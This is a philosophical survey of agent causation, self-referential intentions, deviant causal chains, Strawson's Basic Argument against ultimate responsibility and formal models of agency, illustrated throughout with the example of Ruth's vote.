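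She concludes that no combination of states and events, in a picture without people, could amount to someone's doing something. But a supporter of the standard theory need not accept that the picture has no people in it, because the desire and the intention are Ruth's. We can describe how water dissolves sugar entirely in terms of events and states, and we don't normally conclude that the water has vanished. Clarke remarks that if causation by substances is fundamental everywhere, a "disappearing solvent" objection should work as well as a disappearing agent objection. If it is not fundamental elsewhere, the objector has to show that action is an exception, which Clarke thinks is a heavy burden.

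Hornsby does show that we may have no way of saying which events make up an action without mentioning a person's capacity to act. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will define action in terms of events alone, but it doesn't exclude the weaker view that events realise each action. Her case against Velleman is stronger. Someone who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys a newspaper on the way to the bus expresses no deep values and needs no unusual self-control. Nothing about her behaviour requires a special mental state to explain how she comes to be the one doing it.

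### What the agent causes, in four theories

Derk Pereboom's "disappearing agent" argument is about free will. Suppose Ruth has moral motives for deciding to vote for a motion and equally strong self-interested motives against deciding to do so. If the only causes are events such as her having these motives, and they give the decision a probability of about one half, then nothing settles whether she makes it. So Ruth doesn't settle it either. Pereboom thinks a free agent would have to cause the decision herself, as a substance.

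Clarke replies that Ruth settles the matter when she decides. Nothing earlier settled it or needed to. Clarke argues that this is so even if her causing something consists wholly in events causing events. Those events could have occurred without her making the decision, so they did not settle whether she would make it, but she settled it by deciding. Pereboom could say that "settling" requires irreducible causation by the agent. But then people who explain decisions by events would have no reason to accept that free decisions require settling.

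Philosophers who do bring in the agent as a cause give her different things to cause.

On O'Connor's account, an agent who decides to raise her arm causes an intention to begin, and her arm rises later. In the version he published in 2000, no event causes the intention to begin.

In Clarke's 1993 theory, the agent causes her decision, and so do mental events such as her recognising reasons for it. Because a decision is an action, this claim invites the regress of causings. The theory could avoid the regress if the effect were the start of the intention instead.

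Helen Steward holds that to act is to settle a question that was open until then, such as whether an arm will go up. On her view, the action is the agent's causing of an event, such as the arm's movement. She allows that other events can also be causes.

E. J. Lowe holds that all causation is fundamentally causation by substances, so agents are no exception. To say that one event caused another is to say that one substance, by acting in some way, caused another to act in some way. A stone causes a window to shatter by hitting it, and Ruth can similarly cause her arm to rise. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* lists Lowe among those who think that free actions need not have causes. So the event Ruth causes, her arm's rising, is a result of what she does, and her free action itself may have no cause.

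Lowe's approach answers the objection that agent causation makes people an exception to the rest of nature, and O'Connor has since adopted the view that all causes are substances. But if electrons are also basic causes of what they do, being a basic cause can't be what sets Ruth apart from an electron.

### Broad's timing objection

Ruth was there before the vote and is still there after it. If she herself caused her arm to rise, why did it rise at noon rather than at ten to twelve?

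Broad (1934), in *Determinism, Indeterminism, and Libertarianism*, raised this difficulty about the effort a person makes in order to strengthen one desire against another. He suspected that believers in free will want something to determine this effort completely, so that it isn't an accident, but want the person to determine it and not events in the person. He thought this was impossible:

1. The effort is a process that begins at a particular time.
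2. If anything determines that a process begins at a certain time, its total cause must include an event leading up to that moment.
3. A person is not an event, and only events have dates.
4. So a person alone cannot be the total cause of the effort.

When we say that a stone broke a window, Broad thinks we are abbreviating. The full statement is that the moving stone's coming into contact with the window at a certain moment started the window's disintegration.

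The argument depends on its second premise, which Broad takes to be self-evident and does not argue for. The premise applies only to events that something determines, and he has no objection in principle to events that nothing fully determines. A radioactive atom may last unchanged for a century and then decay. Physics gives the chance of decay in any hour, but the atom's earlier condition does not explain why it decayed when it did. So explanations by events do not always account for timing either. This does little to help someone who believes in agent causation, because Broad would say that the timing of the decay is an accident, and agent causation was supposed to show why Ruth's vote is not an accident.

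One can also accept the consequence Broad found absurd. In *Free Agents as Cause*, von Wachter (2003) holds that a free action begins with a "choice event" that is due to the agent and not caused by any earlier event. He grants that the person is "in no clear sense earlier than the choice event" and that nothing about her just beforehand could be its cause. He counts this as a reason against using the word "cause", but thinks the word fits on balance, since it was due to her that things went one way and not another. The position is consistent, but if asked what made the choice occur at noon, von Wachter can say only that she made it then.

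A more promising reply is that events cause the action together with the agent. Ruth's arm went up at noon because the chair called for votes then and she heard the call. Her hearing it is an event with a date. Causal pluralists, who think that causes can belong to several basic categories, hold that a substance causes something only when a change in it does, and that a change causes something only when the substance undergoing it does. They can agree with Broad that an event is always among the causes when a stone breaks a window, and still hold that the stone is a cause too. But they have given up the view Broad attacked, that Ruth alone is the total cause.

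### What the agent adds to her reasons

Knowing that Ruth wanted a new library, and that the motion would fund one, helps us understand why she voted for it. Saying that Ruth herself caused her vote doesn't explain why she voted for the motion rather than against it, because she would have been just as much the cause either way.

Agent-causal theorists can reply that they appeal to the agent to explain her control over what she does, not to supply her reason for doing it. But they still need to say how reasons explain her action, which is harder if they deny that reasons cause it. O'Connor answers that Ruth can vote because of her desire for the library without that desire causing anything. It is enough that she had the desire beforehand and believed that voting would help to satisfy it, and that the intention she causes in herself is an intention to vote *in order to* satisfy it.

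The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this with a brush fire that lightning starts after a drought. The dryness explains why the lightning caused a fire, because a fire would have been less likely if the brush had not been so dry. Nobody would look for the explanation in a feature of the fire. Yet for O'Connor, the explanation of why Ruth caused her intention depends on the intention's content. He could fairly answer that intentions have contents and fires do not. Self-deception is a more serious difficulty. Ruth may form an intention to vote for the sake of the library when she is actually moved by a wish to please the chair. Both of O'Connor's conditions are met, so his account would imply that she voted because of her desire for the library.

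#### Clarke's combined view

Clarke's 1993 proposal avoids this problem by letting reasons be causes. In the encyclopedia's illustration, Leo is deciding whether to tell the truth or lie. He recognises reasons for each and intends to make up his mind now. The theory then requires the following:

- There is some chance that his recognising the reasons for honesty, together with his intention to make up his mind, will cause a decision to tell the truth.
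- There is also some chance that his recognising the reasons for lying will, with the same intention, cause a decision to lie.
- By a law of nature, neither decision will occur, and the reasons will not cause it, unless Leo causes it too.

Leo tells the truth. His reasons explain the decision just as they would on the standard theory, but they did not make it inevitable, so he could have lied. His control over which decision he makes consists in the fact that he and these mental events both cause it. The view also has an answer to Broad, because Leo recognises his reasons at a particular time.

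Critics such as O'Connor dispute whether the two kinds of causation can be combined like this. Even if they can, Leo's own contribution is hard to detect, because under the law he causes a decision whenever his reasons do. His decisions would show the same pattern if he contributed nothing and his reasons had the same chances of causing them. His causing a decision explains no feature of what he does beyond what reasons and chance already explain. It only makes the decision his in a stronger sense. Clarke himself had stopped endorsing the theory by 2003, though he continued to set it out.

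#### Martinez's causal pluralism

Clarke had noticed another problem. If Ruth causes something, she presumably does so in virtue of some property she has at the time, such as a power to cause intentions. But then the cause may really be her having or using that power, which is an event. Ann Whittle replies that "in virtue of" need not introduce a cause. For example, a stone falls in virtue of the laws of nature, but the laws don't cause it to fall.

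Martinez (2024), in *Rethinking Agent Causation*, is willing to grant Whittle's distinction but asks why it should matter to anyone's freedom. He contrasts two possible causes, which in Ruth's case would be:

- Ruth's exercising her agent-causal power at noon.
- Ruth herself, in virtue of exercising her agent-causal power at noon.

Suppose Ruth's action could be caused either by an event involving her mental states or by Ruth herself, who is a substance. Martinez sees no difference between these causes that could make Ruth free in one case and not in the other, and he challenges agent-causal theorists to find one. His own view, Causal Pluralism, is that a free action could have either kind of cause. Clarke's theory requires both kinds, so it would be false if all basic causes were events, but Martinez's could still be true.

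This gives agent causation a dated cause, which is what Broad demanded, but it does not explain why Ruth exercised her power at noon. It also faces a problem about what the exercise is. If exercising a power to cause an intention is the same thing as causing the intention, then the start of the intention is part of the exercise. A cause has to be distinct from its effect, so the exercise cannot be the cause of the intention. If the exercise is instead a separate event, we can ask whether Ruth causes that event too, and the regress of causings may return.

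Still, Martinez has separated two questions that the debate usually treats as one. The first is whether causes are substances or events, which is a question about causation in general and applies to stones as much as to voters. The second is whether a person such as Ruth contributes anything to her vote beyond what her desires, beliefs and intentions contribute. Someone who thinks that all causes are events can still answer yes to the second question.

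### What each side would put in the graph

The causal graph of the vote, D → I → A (desire, intention, arm), has no node for Ruth herself. Each side therefore has to choose a variable to represent her role or explain why there shouldn't be one.

| View | What goes in the graph |
|---|---|
| Standard theory | D, I and perhaps a variable for Ruth's belief that raising her arm will help. Nothing else stands for Ruth. |
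| Velleman | A further variable for her desire to act in accordance with reasons, with an arrow into I. |
| Hornsby | A variable for whether Ruth tries to raise her arm, with an arrow into A. No node is her action, because A is only whether the arm rises. |
| O'Connor | A variable E for whether Ruth exercises her power to cause the intention, with an arrow into I. |
| Clarke (1993) | Arrows into I from both D and E. |
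| Martinez | E again, whether the basic cause is the exercise or Ruth. |

O'Connor denies that reasons cause what the agent causes, but Martinez reports that, for O'Connor, reasons shape how likely the agent is to act in various ways. If so, an intervention that gave Ruth the desire would change the chance that she exercises her power. An arrow from D to E means only this, so O'Connor's graph would include that arrow. He can still say that the desire is not a cause in his sense, but the graph does not represent that distinction.

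In Clarke's version, the simplest equation for the intention is I = D × E, which means that Ruth forms the intention only if she has the desire and exercises her power. E replaces the noise term N₂ in the original model. Supporters of the standard theory will say that N₂ stands for other events in Ruth's brain, or for chance, while supporters of agent causation will say that it includes Ruth's own contribution. If the term equals 1 nine times out of ten on both readings, every intervention on D, I or A has the same effect on both, and no record of Ruth's votes could show which reading is right.

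## Intentions that represent themselves as causes

The graph of the vote treats Ruth's intention as a cause but leaves out what she intends. Gilbert Harman, in his 1976 paper "Practical Reasoning", and John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), both thought the obvious description, that she intends to raise her arm, was incomplete. On their view, she intends that she will raise her arm because of this very intention. So the intention's content (what it represents) includes the intention itself as a cause.

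Searle begins with what it takes to satisfy a mental state. A belief is satisfied if things are as the belief represents them, and a desire is satisfied if what the person wants comes about. But a person can perform the action she intended without satisfying her intention. Suppose Ruth decides at ten to twelve to raise her arm at noon, when there will be a vote. She forgets about the vote, and at noon she raises her arm to wave to a friend. She has not carried out her intention. If she intended to raise her arm because of that intention, the wave does not satisfy it.

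### Two intentions in one vote

People often act without first deciding to. *The content of intentions* (Pacherie, 2000) repeats Searle's example of someone who is sitting in a chair thinking about philosophy and suddenly gets up and paces about. Searle therefore distinguishes a prior intention, which a person forms before acting, from an intention in action, which accompanies the movement and causes it. Every action includes an intention in action, but only some actions follow a prior intention.

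If Ruth makes up her mind at ten to twelve and votes at noon, she has one of each, with these contents:

- Prior intention: this prior intention causes an intention in action, which causes my arm to go up.
- Intention in action: this intention in action causes my arm to go up.

For Searle, an action is the whole sequence in which an intention in action causes a movement. Ruth's prior intention is therefore about her whole action, while her intention in action is only about the movement, her arm's rising. The intention in action is also more specific, since it determines how fast her arm rises and by what path.

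Joëlle Proust, in *Action*, a chapter of the collection *John Searle*, uses a notation that separates what an intention represents from what actually happens. With "ia" for the intention in action and "bm" for the bodily movement, a simple action looks like this:

ia (this ia causes bm) CAUSES BM

The brackets hold the content, and the capitals stand for real causation. An intention in action can have its usual content without causing the movement, as in the case Pacherie mentions of a patient, described by William James, who had no feeling in one arm. He closed his eyes and tried to raise the arm while, unknown to him, someone held it down. When he looked, he was surprised to find that it had not moved.

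### The climber

Davidson's climber is the standard test for theories of this kind. A man is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They caused the movement, and they would have been reasons for it, so the standard causal theory seems to count it as intentional, even though he never chose to let go. Davidson concluded that the attitudes must cause the movement "in the right way", and he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

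Whether self-reference excludes the case depends on how far the climber gets before his nerves fail.

1. *He has only the want and the belief.* Searle's theory excludes this version because the climber has no intention in action. Self-reference contributes nothing, since requiring an intention in action of any sort would have excluded it too.
2. *He has decided to let go in a minute, and the decision unnerves him.* Now he has a prior intention. If its content is just that his grip loosens because of this intention, the content is satisfied, because the intention did make his grip loosen. Harman could object that the climber intended to *do* something and that a slip is not a doing. That is true, but it relies on the distinction between doing and happening that the theory was supposed to explain. Searle's longer content works better. It requires the prior intention to operate by way of an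 intention in action, and here there was none.
3. *He begins to let go.* He forms the intention to open his hand now, but this unnerves him before any signal reaches his fingers, and his grip gives way. The content of his intention in action was that it would cause his grip to loosen, and it did. Yet he still didn't drop his companion intentionally.

Keil argues in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that bringing in intentions does not remove the problem, because the climber can still lose control of his hands after forming an intention to act immediately. He also reports a variant from Alfred Mele in which the signals do reach the muscles and the fingers start to move, but the movement frightens the climber and his grip then fails.

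Self-reference works well for excluding coincidences such as Ruth's wave, where the intended thing happens for some other reason. But adding "because of this intention" doesn't exclude the climber's slip, since his intention did cause it. The requirement of an intermediate step excludes the second version, but nothing in Searle's two contents excludes the third.

### What has to be added

Searle saw that something could still go wrong between the intention in action and the movement. He imagines that his arm is rigged so that whenever he tries to raise it, somebody else makes it go up. He rules out such cases by stipulating that the causal route may not run through other agents or other intentional states, meaning states that are about something. Proust objects to solving the problem by stipulation. The stipulation is also too narrow. Pacherie adapts a case of Searle's in which electrodes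 detect a man's intention to raise his arm and switch on a magnet in the ceiling, which pulls up his metal watch and his arm with it. No other agent intervenes, and his arm goes up as a result of his intention in action, but he has not raised it in the ordinary sense. The stipulation rules out the climber's case only if his nervousness is about something.

One remedy is to add more to the intention's content. Pacherie suggests that an intention in action represents the process by which the arm is to go up, as well as the fact that it goes up. The movement caused by the magnet then fails to satisfy the man's intention, because that intention represented his own effort and not a tug at the wrist. The climber's slip fails too, because it did not happen through the controlled opening of the hand that he intended.

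Keil doubts that intentions are detailed enough for this sort of solution. He compares them to novels. Flaubert does not tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact of the matter, and intentions likewise leave most of what will happen unspecified. The climber had no view about whether nerves might loosen his grip, so the slip contradicted nothing in his plan. Keil suggests that a person can say only afterwards, "I didn't mean to do it like that." This fits how people talk, but it doesn't help a theory that defines action by its causes, because what someone says later cannot have caused the movement.

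Another remedy leaves the content of the intention unchanged and requires the movement to be sensitive to what the agent intends. If the climber had been acting and had intended to open his hand one finger at a time, it would have opened that way. A nervous slip would have been much the same whatever he had intended. This requirement excludes all three versions of the case and Mele's variant. Keil objects that the climber could not know beforehand how his hand would have moved if he had intended something else. But the condition requires only that the movement depend on his intention, which it can do without his knowing how.

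Even so, sensitivity may not be enough. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* discusses Christopher Peacocke's case of a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intention from her brain and then deliberately stimulates her nerves to produce exactly the movement she intended. The movement is fully sensitive to her intention, but Peacocke denies that it is her action. John Bishop contrasts this with a case in which an assistant merely holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves, and the patient does seem to act. Bishop explains the difference by saying that in an ordinary action, information about how the movement is going returns to the agent's brain, whereas the neurophysiologist keeps it. He therefore requires that such feedback go to the agent if it goes to anyone. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* replies that the neurophysiologist could pass the information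 on to the patient.

This pair of cases is also awkward for Pacherie's remedy. If the process an intention represents includes the ordinary working of the nerves, the patient with the wires does not carry out her intention, though she seems to. If it includes only features such as the force and path of the movement, the neurophysiologist can reproduce them all. No one has yet found a condition that sorts every case correctly. For the climber, though, sensitivity is enough, and his intention does not have to represent it.

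### Mele's objections

If a condition on causes can do this without being part of an intention's content, the intention may not need to represent itself. Mele argued in 1987 that the main arguments for the self-reference thesis fail and that the thesis has problems of its own. He asks what someone intends when he intends to clean his stove today. A natural answer would describe a plan involving the stove and perhaps a brush and hot water, and it is far from obvious that the plan would include the man's own intention. Mele instead takes the content of an intention to be a plan of action.

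Someone who takes this view can still say that Ruth's wave did not carry out her intention to vote, because carrying out a plan requires more than events that match it. Similarly, although a recipe is not one of its own ingredients, a cook has made a cake from it only if it guided the baking.

Plans also handle some deviant cases better. In Daniel Bennett's example, a gunman shoots at a man and misses, but the noise startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. If the gunman intended that the man die because of this very intention, his intention was satisfied, whereas a plan for the bullet to hit the man would have failed. Keil warns that this account is incomplete, because hardly anything goes exactly according to plan. A footballer still scores intentionally if the goalkeeper's fingertips slightly deflect the ball on its way in. A plan to open one's hand also specifies no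 more about nerves than Searle's content does, so plans too need a condition such as sensitivity.

Mele's proposal therefore removes a reason to think that intentions refer to themselves, though it doesn't solve the problem of the climber. Both accounts need a further condition on how the intention causes the movement, and with that condition, self-reference adds little.

### Whether children and animals could have such intentions

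A two-year-old who reaches for a biscuit acts intentionally, but it is hard to believe that she is thinking about her intention and what it will cause. It is even harder to believe this of a cat. Pacherie reports that David Armstrong, Tyler Burge and John McDowell all raised this kind of objection. They agreed that an intention is satisfied only if it causes what the person intends, but they thought Searle had made the content of intentions too sophisticated by building this requirement into it.

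Searle replied in 1991 that his critics had confused a theorist's description of an intention's content with the way the agent represents that content. The theorist uses the concepts of intention and cause to say when the child's intention is satisfied, but the child needs neither concept to have that intention. Harman similarly held that she does not need a second intention about her first one.

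When a child looks out of the window and says, "It's raining," what she says is true only if it is raining where she is, but she need not have thought about places. Similarly, an intention may refer to itself only in the conditions that satisfy it, without the agent thinking about the intention. A child's intention to reach for a biscuit is satisfied if that intention gets her hand to the biscuit, but not if her brother happens to push her hand there.

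This answers the objection that young children could not have intentions if the thesis were true. It also brings Searle close to his critics, who never denied that an intention has to cause the action in order to be satisfied. They still disagree about whether this requirement is part of the intention's content or only of its conditions of satisfaction. Pacherie thinks that Searle is entitled to his distinction but needs to explain how an intention could represent its own causal role without using concepts.

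#### Pacherie on motor content

Pacherie starts from the idea that the content of an intention in action is non-conceptual, which means that someone can have the intention without having the concepts needed to describe it. Ruth can raise her arm in countless slightly different ways, and she has no concept for most of them. Pacherie identifies intentions in action with what the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod calls motor representations. These represent the body as producing forces, and represent objects in terms of what the body can do with them. Someone might describe a strip of wood as a long rectangle, but a motor representation presents it as something to grasp between finger and thumb. Brain damage can impair the descriptive kind of representation and leave the motor kind intact. Goodale and others reported in 1991 on a patient with brain damage who could not recognise objects but still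 shaped her hand correctly when she reached for them.

Pacherie uses another example to test whether an intention in action still needs to refer to itself if it represents a movement as a bodily process of this sort. At ten o'clock, a speaker is about to drink from a glass when a loud noise makes him forget about it. Five minutes later he forms a new intention to drink, and he drinks. He and the glass are in the same positions as before, so he goes through exactly the process that his first intention represented. But he acted on the second intention and not the first, so something has to tie each intention to its own occasion.

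For Pacherie, perception ties the intention to the action. The first intention included the speaker's perception of the glass at ten o'clock, and represented that perception as part of the process of reaching. At five past ten, a later perception guided his hand, so what happened did not satisfy the first intention. She concludes that the self-reference is real, but that it follows from the way an intention in action represents a process and from the perceptions the intention includes, rather than being a separate ingredient.

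If she is right, a child or a cat can have intentions in action that refer to themselves without thinking about intentions at all. In Searle's account, however, a prior intention represents the intention in action that it will cause. Pacherie accepts that this requires concepts of the actions in question and some conscious grasp of one's own intentions in action, which she tries to explain through motor imagery, the experience of imagining oneself making a movement. Still, a child would need a good deal more to intend to have a biscuit after her nap than to reach for one now.

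McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, avoids this demand with a simpler picture. A woman on the kerb intends to cross the street when the light turns green. According to Searle, her prior intention then generates new intentions in action, which are about the movements of her legs. McDowell thinks that the intention she already had becomes an intention in action when the light changes, and that it is still an intention to cross the street. If there is only one intention, it does not have to represent itself as the cause of another. She only needs to keep track of the time and of how far she has got.

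McDowell's picture also neatly describes the second climber, whose intention to let go never became an intention in action. But it does not specify what has to happen in his nerves and muscles for an intention to be "in action", so it would not satisfy anyone who wants to explain action in terms of events.

### Representing oneself as a cause and causing oneself

A "causally self-referential" intention represents itself as the cause of an action, but the thesis does not imply that the intention causes itself. When Ruth votes, her intention in action causes her arm to rise and represents itself as the cause of that movement. The intention has other causes, such as her wanting the motion to pass and her hearing the chair call for votes. Similarly, a letter containing the words "by this letter I resign" refers to itself and ends the writer's employment, but it exists because someone wrote it.

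The same is true of prior intentions, because a prior intention represents itself as causing an intention in action and, through it, a movement. In the graph of the vote, Ruth's intention represents the arrow from I to A, but this does not add an arrow from I back to itself or guarantee that her arm will go up. If she has a cramp, I is 1 and A is 0, and her intention, like that of James's patient, represents itself as the cause of a movement that never happens.

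## Whether an action can originate in the agent

Ruth's intention made her arm go up, but the intention had causes too. Suppose she wanted the motion to pass because a leaflet had persuaded her, and it persuaded her only because her parents had taught her to care about libraries. If we can trace her vote back like this, Ruth may seem only to pass on the effects of earlier causes, as a domino passes on a push. A well-known argument about responsibility starts from this thought.

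### The Basic Argument

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody is ever ultimately responsible for anything. He explains this kind of responsibility with the story of heaven and hell. If people have it, then it at least makes sense to suppose that eternal bliss or torment could be a just return for what they did. (One can understand the idea without believing in either place.) He calls his case the Basic Argument. Applied to Ruth's vote, it runs as follows:

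1. Ruth votes as she does, in the situation she is in, because of the way she is mentally.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for her vote, she must be ultimately responsible for the way she is, at least in the mental respects that matter.
3. To be ultimately responsible for the way she is, she must have deliberately chosen to be that way and succeeded in becoming so.
4. She could make such a choice only if she already had preferences or values to choose by.
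5. She would have to be ultimately responsible for those values too, so she must have chosen them, using values she had even earlier.
6. The same goes for the earlier values, and so on. Ruth would have to complete an endless series of choices, which is impossible.
7. So she is not ultimately responsible for her vote.

Step 3 requires more than causing. If Ruth had carelessly fallen off a ladder and the knock on the head had made her more generous, she would have caused the change in her character without choosing it.

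Strawson accepts that people can change themselves. Ruth may have decided at twenty to become less selfish, and managed it. But both her wish to change and her success depended on what she was like at twenty. Chance wouldn't make her responsible either, since she is no more responsible for a random event in her brain than for her upbringing. The argument is therefore meant to hold whether or not what has already happened necessitates everything that happens next, as determinism claims.

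The regress of causings is a problem only for people who say that agents cause their actions, but the regress in the Basic Argument, which goes back through a person's life, applies whatever one thinks about causation by agents.

Strawson also gives a shorter version of the argument. Nothing can be *causa sui*, the cause of itself, but a person would have to be *causa sui* in certain mental respects to be ultimately responsible. He quotes Nietzsche, who in section 21 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) called the *causa sui* "the best self-contradiction that has been conceived so far". Nietzsche thought that people who want to bear the whole responsibility for their actions, leaving none to God, ancestors, chance or society, are asking to be *causa sui*. He compared them to Baron Münchhausen, who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

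No single step in Ruth's history involves strict self-causation. Her decision at twenty caused her character at thirty, and the two are distinct. Self-causation is needed only to stop the series, because a first choice that met the requirement would have to produce the values that guided it.

### Which step each reply rejects

Compatibilists, who think that people can act freely and responsibly even if determinism is true, reject step 2. They think Ruth is responsible for her vote, however she came by her values, as long as nothing like a threat, a compulsion or a hypnotist's command made her cast it.

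In a later paper, *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson agrees that normal adults are responsible in this sense, but he denies that such responsibility could ever make heaven or hell just. Many compatibilists would agree. They think nobody needs the stronger kind of responsibility, so they dispute the argument's importance more than its conclusion.

Strawson answers that most people believe they have the stronger kind. He imagines a shopper about to spend his last ten-pound note on a cake when he sees someone on the steps of the shop shaking a tin for Oxfam. What happens next seems to the shopper to be entirely up to him, even if he believes in determinism. Strawson also reports that, in fifteen years, only two of the students he discussed the argument with rejected it.

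The shopper example does not support step 2 well, though. He feels responsible simply because he knows he is choosing, and he has not thought about whether he chose his own character. Strawson acknowledges that ordinary thought contains both the idea that awareness of a choice is enough for responsibility and the idea that we must somehow be answerable for how we are. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, objects that common sense therefore both supports and contradicts the demand for self-creation. If that is right, ordinary belief cannot establish step 2. This is the most doubtful step in the argument, and Strawson offers little else to support it because he thinks it hardly needs defending.

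#### Kane's self-forming actions

Robert Kane accepts step 2 but thinks the series of choices can have a beginning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that Ruth can be ultimately responsible even for a vote that her character made inevitable, as long as her character came partly from her own earlier free actions that nothing determined. He calls these self-forming actions. In effect he rejects step 5, because a self-forming action can be ultimately hers even though she did not choose all the motives behind it.

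Self-forming actions occur when a person is torn. Suppose Ruth has promised a friend to vote for the motion and then learns that it will raise her taxes. She thinks she ought to keep her word, and she makes an effort of will to resist the temptation to break it. Kane says the strength of this effort is indeterminate, much as a particle may have no exact position, so nothing settles beforehand whether it will succeed. She chooses for a reason either way, and her choice makes that reason the one she most wants to act on.

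The usual objection is that the outcome is then a matter of luck. Everything about Ruth up to the moment of choice is compatible with her either keeping or breaking the promise. Kane replies with the case of a man who hits a glass tabletop, trying to shatter it. Even if it is undetermined whether the glass will break, the man may well be responsible if it does, because he succeeded in doing what he was trying to do. Kane says that Ruth is trying to make both choices at once, so whichever she makes, she succeeds in doing something she was trying to do.

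It is odd to suppose that a sensible person tries to make two choices she knows are incompatible. A deeper difficulty is that the man broke the table freely only if he freely tried to break it, so Kane has to explain why Ruth's efforts are free. He says that earlier free choices influenced them, but a child's first self-forming action has no earlier free choices behind it, so the regress returns.

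Alfred Mele suggests that responsibility can build up from very small beginnings. A small boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves slight credit, even if there was a chance that he would snatch it, and he can become more responsible from there. This is a sensible account of how we treat children. But if nobody can have the kind of responsibility that the Basic Argument is about, the boy can't have even a small amount of it.

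#### An agent that nothing causes to act

Kane has no more patience than Nietzsche with the *causa sui*. As von Wachter (2021), in *Real Free Will*, points out, Kane applies Nietzsche's remark to libertarians who rely on immaterial minds, agent causes and prime movers unmoved. (Libertarians, in this debate, are people who believe that we have free will and that determinism is therefore false.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that agent causation seems to let an action originate in the agent because an agent is literally an uncaused cause. Events involving the agent can be effects, but the agent herself is not the kind of thing that can be an effect.

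Strawson considers a view of this sort, which he associates with C. A. Campbell, as another way of rejecting step 2. On this view, Ruth has a self independent of her character. Her character inclines her one way or the other, but her self takes note of this and decides, so she can be responsible for the decision without being responsible for her character. Strawson replies that the self must decide as it does because of the way *it* is, or else partly by chance. Ruth did not choose what her self is like, so the same argument applies to her self.

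A defender of agent causation can resist this by rejecting step 1, which Strawson thinks nobody can seriously dispute. Von Wachter, for example, denies that any process leads up to the choice event that begins a free action, even one that only gives the event a certain probability. He argues that acting seems this way to us, and that we should believe it is this way unless we have stronger reasons against it. Strawson could reply that Ruth must have voted for the motion because some reasons weighed more with her than others, and that how much they weighed was part of the way she was. If nothing about her explains the vote, it is hard to see why she deserves credit for it.

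Even if Strawson is right here, he has not shown that actions never start with their agents. If Ruth's choice has no earlier cause and she brings it about, then it starts with her, even though she had no say in becoming the kind of person who would make it. Origination is therefore different from ultimate responsibility, and someone who believes in agent causation could claim that agents originate their actions without claiming that they are ultimately responsible for them.

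### Being the active side

By Strawson's argument, Ruth is no more ultimately responsible for her vote than for a knee jerk. But the vote comes from her much more than the knee jerk does. Researchers who study simple organisms and simulated creatures have tried to define this difference precisely, and most treat it as a matter of degree.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) requires an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual and to regulate its interactions with them by its own norms, so that it can succeed or fail. The agent must also be the active side in those interactions, a condition the paper calls interactional asymmetry.

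The obvious explanation of this asymmetry is that the agent causes its actions and the environment does not, but they find counterexamples to two ways of making that precise. One is to say that the cause is whichever side supplies the energy. A cell that pumps ions through its membrane spends its own energy, whereas a cell that swells because water seeps in does not. The counterexample is a bird gliding towards a target. The wind carries the bird, which moves its wings only slightly, but the gliding is surely something the bird does.

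The other proposal is to test statistically whether changes in the agent reliably precede and predict changes around it. Such a test has difficulty distinguishing a dive into the sea, which is an action, from a fall off a cliff, which is not. Gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, and the physical situations are almost the same except for a fraction of a second at the top.

Barandiaran and colleagues therefore give up on defining the asymmetry as causation and use a weaker idea, modulation. They express it in three equations:

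- dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
- dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
- Δp = H(S), during some interval T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. Q covers the conditions under which they interact, such as whether the agent is standing on solid ground. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. The equation for p gives the agent a special role, because it describes the agent changing some of the conditions. A diver who tenses her legs and jumps changes the condition from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then pulls her down. The same muscle movements on a lawn would produce only a hop, so the effect depends on the rest of Q.

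This account covers both the bird and the diver. It also explains why Ruth does not act when her neighbour pulls up her arm, since the neighbour changes the conditions. But being the active side is not enough for agency. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of the tremors, but the tremors follow no norm. When a mother warms her kitten, the warmth serves the kitten's own needs, but the kitten is not the agent because the mother is the active one. A bacterium that swims towards food under the control of its own metabolism meets every requirement for agency.

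The environment can change the conditions too, as when a gust of wind blows a walker off the cliff. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for such accidents and say that an agent modulates the interaction "systematically and repeatedly". The asymmetry is therefore a matter of how often and how reliably each side changes the conditions. We can use it to tell which side is acting now, but every change the agent makes could still have earlier causes outside the agent. By the first equation, the diver's state depends on her environment, and she may have jumped because a friend shouted to her from the water.

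Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, has since returned to the language of causes. He argues that autonomous systems far from equilibrium, which must keep working to continue to exist, are the basis of a form of causality specific to agents.

#### Measuring influence in each direction

Some formal models treat agent and environment symmetrically. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as anything that takes a history of signals and gives probabilities for its next action, and an environment as anything that does the same for the next observation. If we swap the labels "action" and "observation", every agent becomes an environment and vice versa. We therefore cannot tell from the exchange of signals alone which side is active.

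An experimenter can get further by intervening. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. Their row had 210 cells joined in a ring. Ten cells stood for the agent and followed one rule, while the other 200 stood for the environment and followed another. The researchers flipped one cell at a time and recorded which other cells ended up different from how they would otherwise have been. If X is the average effect of the agent's cells on the environment and Y is the average effect in the other direction, the balance between them is:

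(X − Y) / (X + Y)

This is 1 if all the influence runs outward and −1 if it all runs inward. The researchers also calculated a score that multiplies X − Y by how well the ten cells retained a disturbance. Across 2,000 pairs of rules, this score was positive for 36.25 per cent, negative for 45 per cent and zero for the rest. So there was no general tendency for the part they had labelled the agent to dominate. The direction could also depend on size. For one pair of rules, the balance was −0.438 when the agent was six cells wide and +0.115 when it was twenty. (Widening the agent changes which rule some cells follow, so this was a change to the system as well as to its boundary.)

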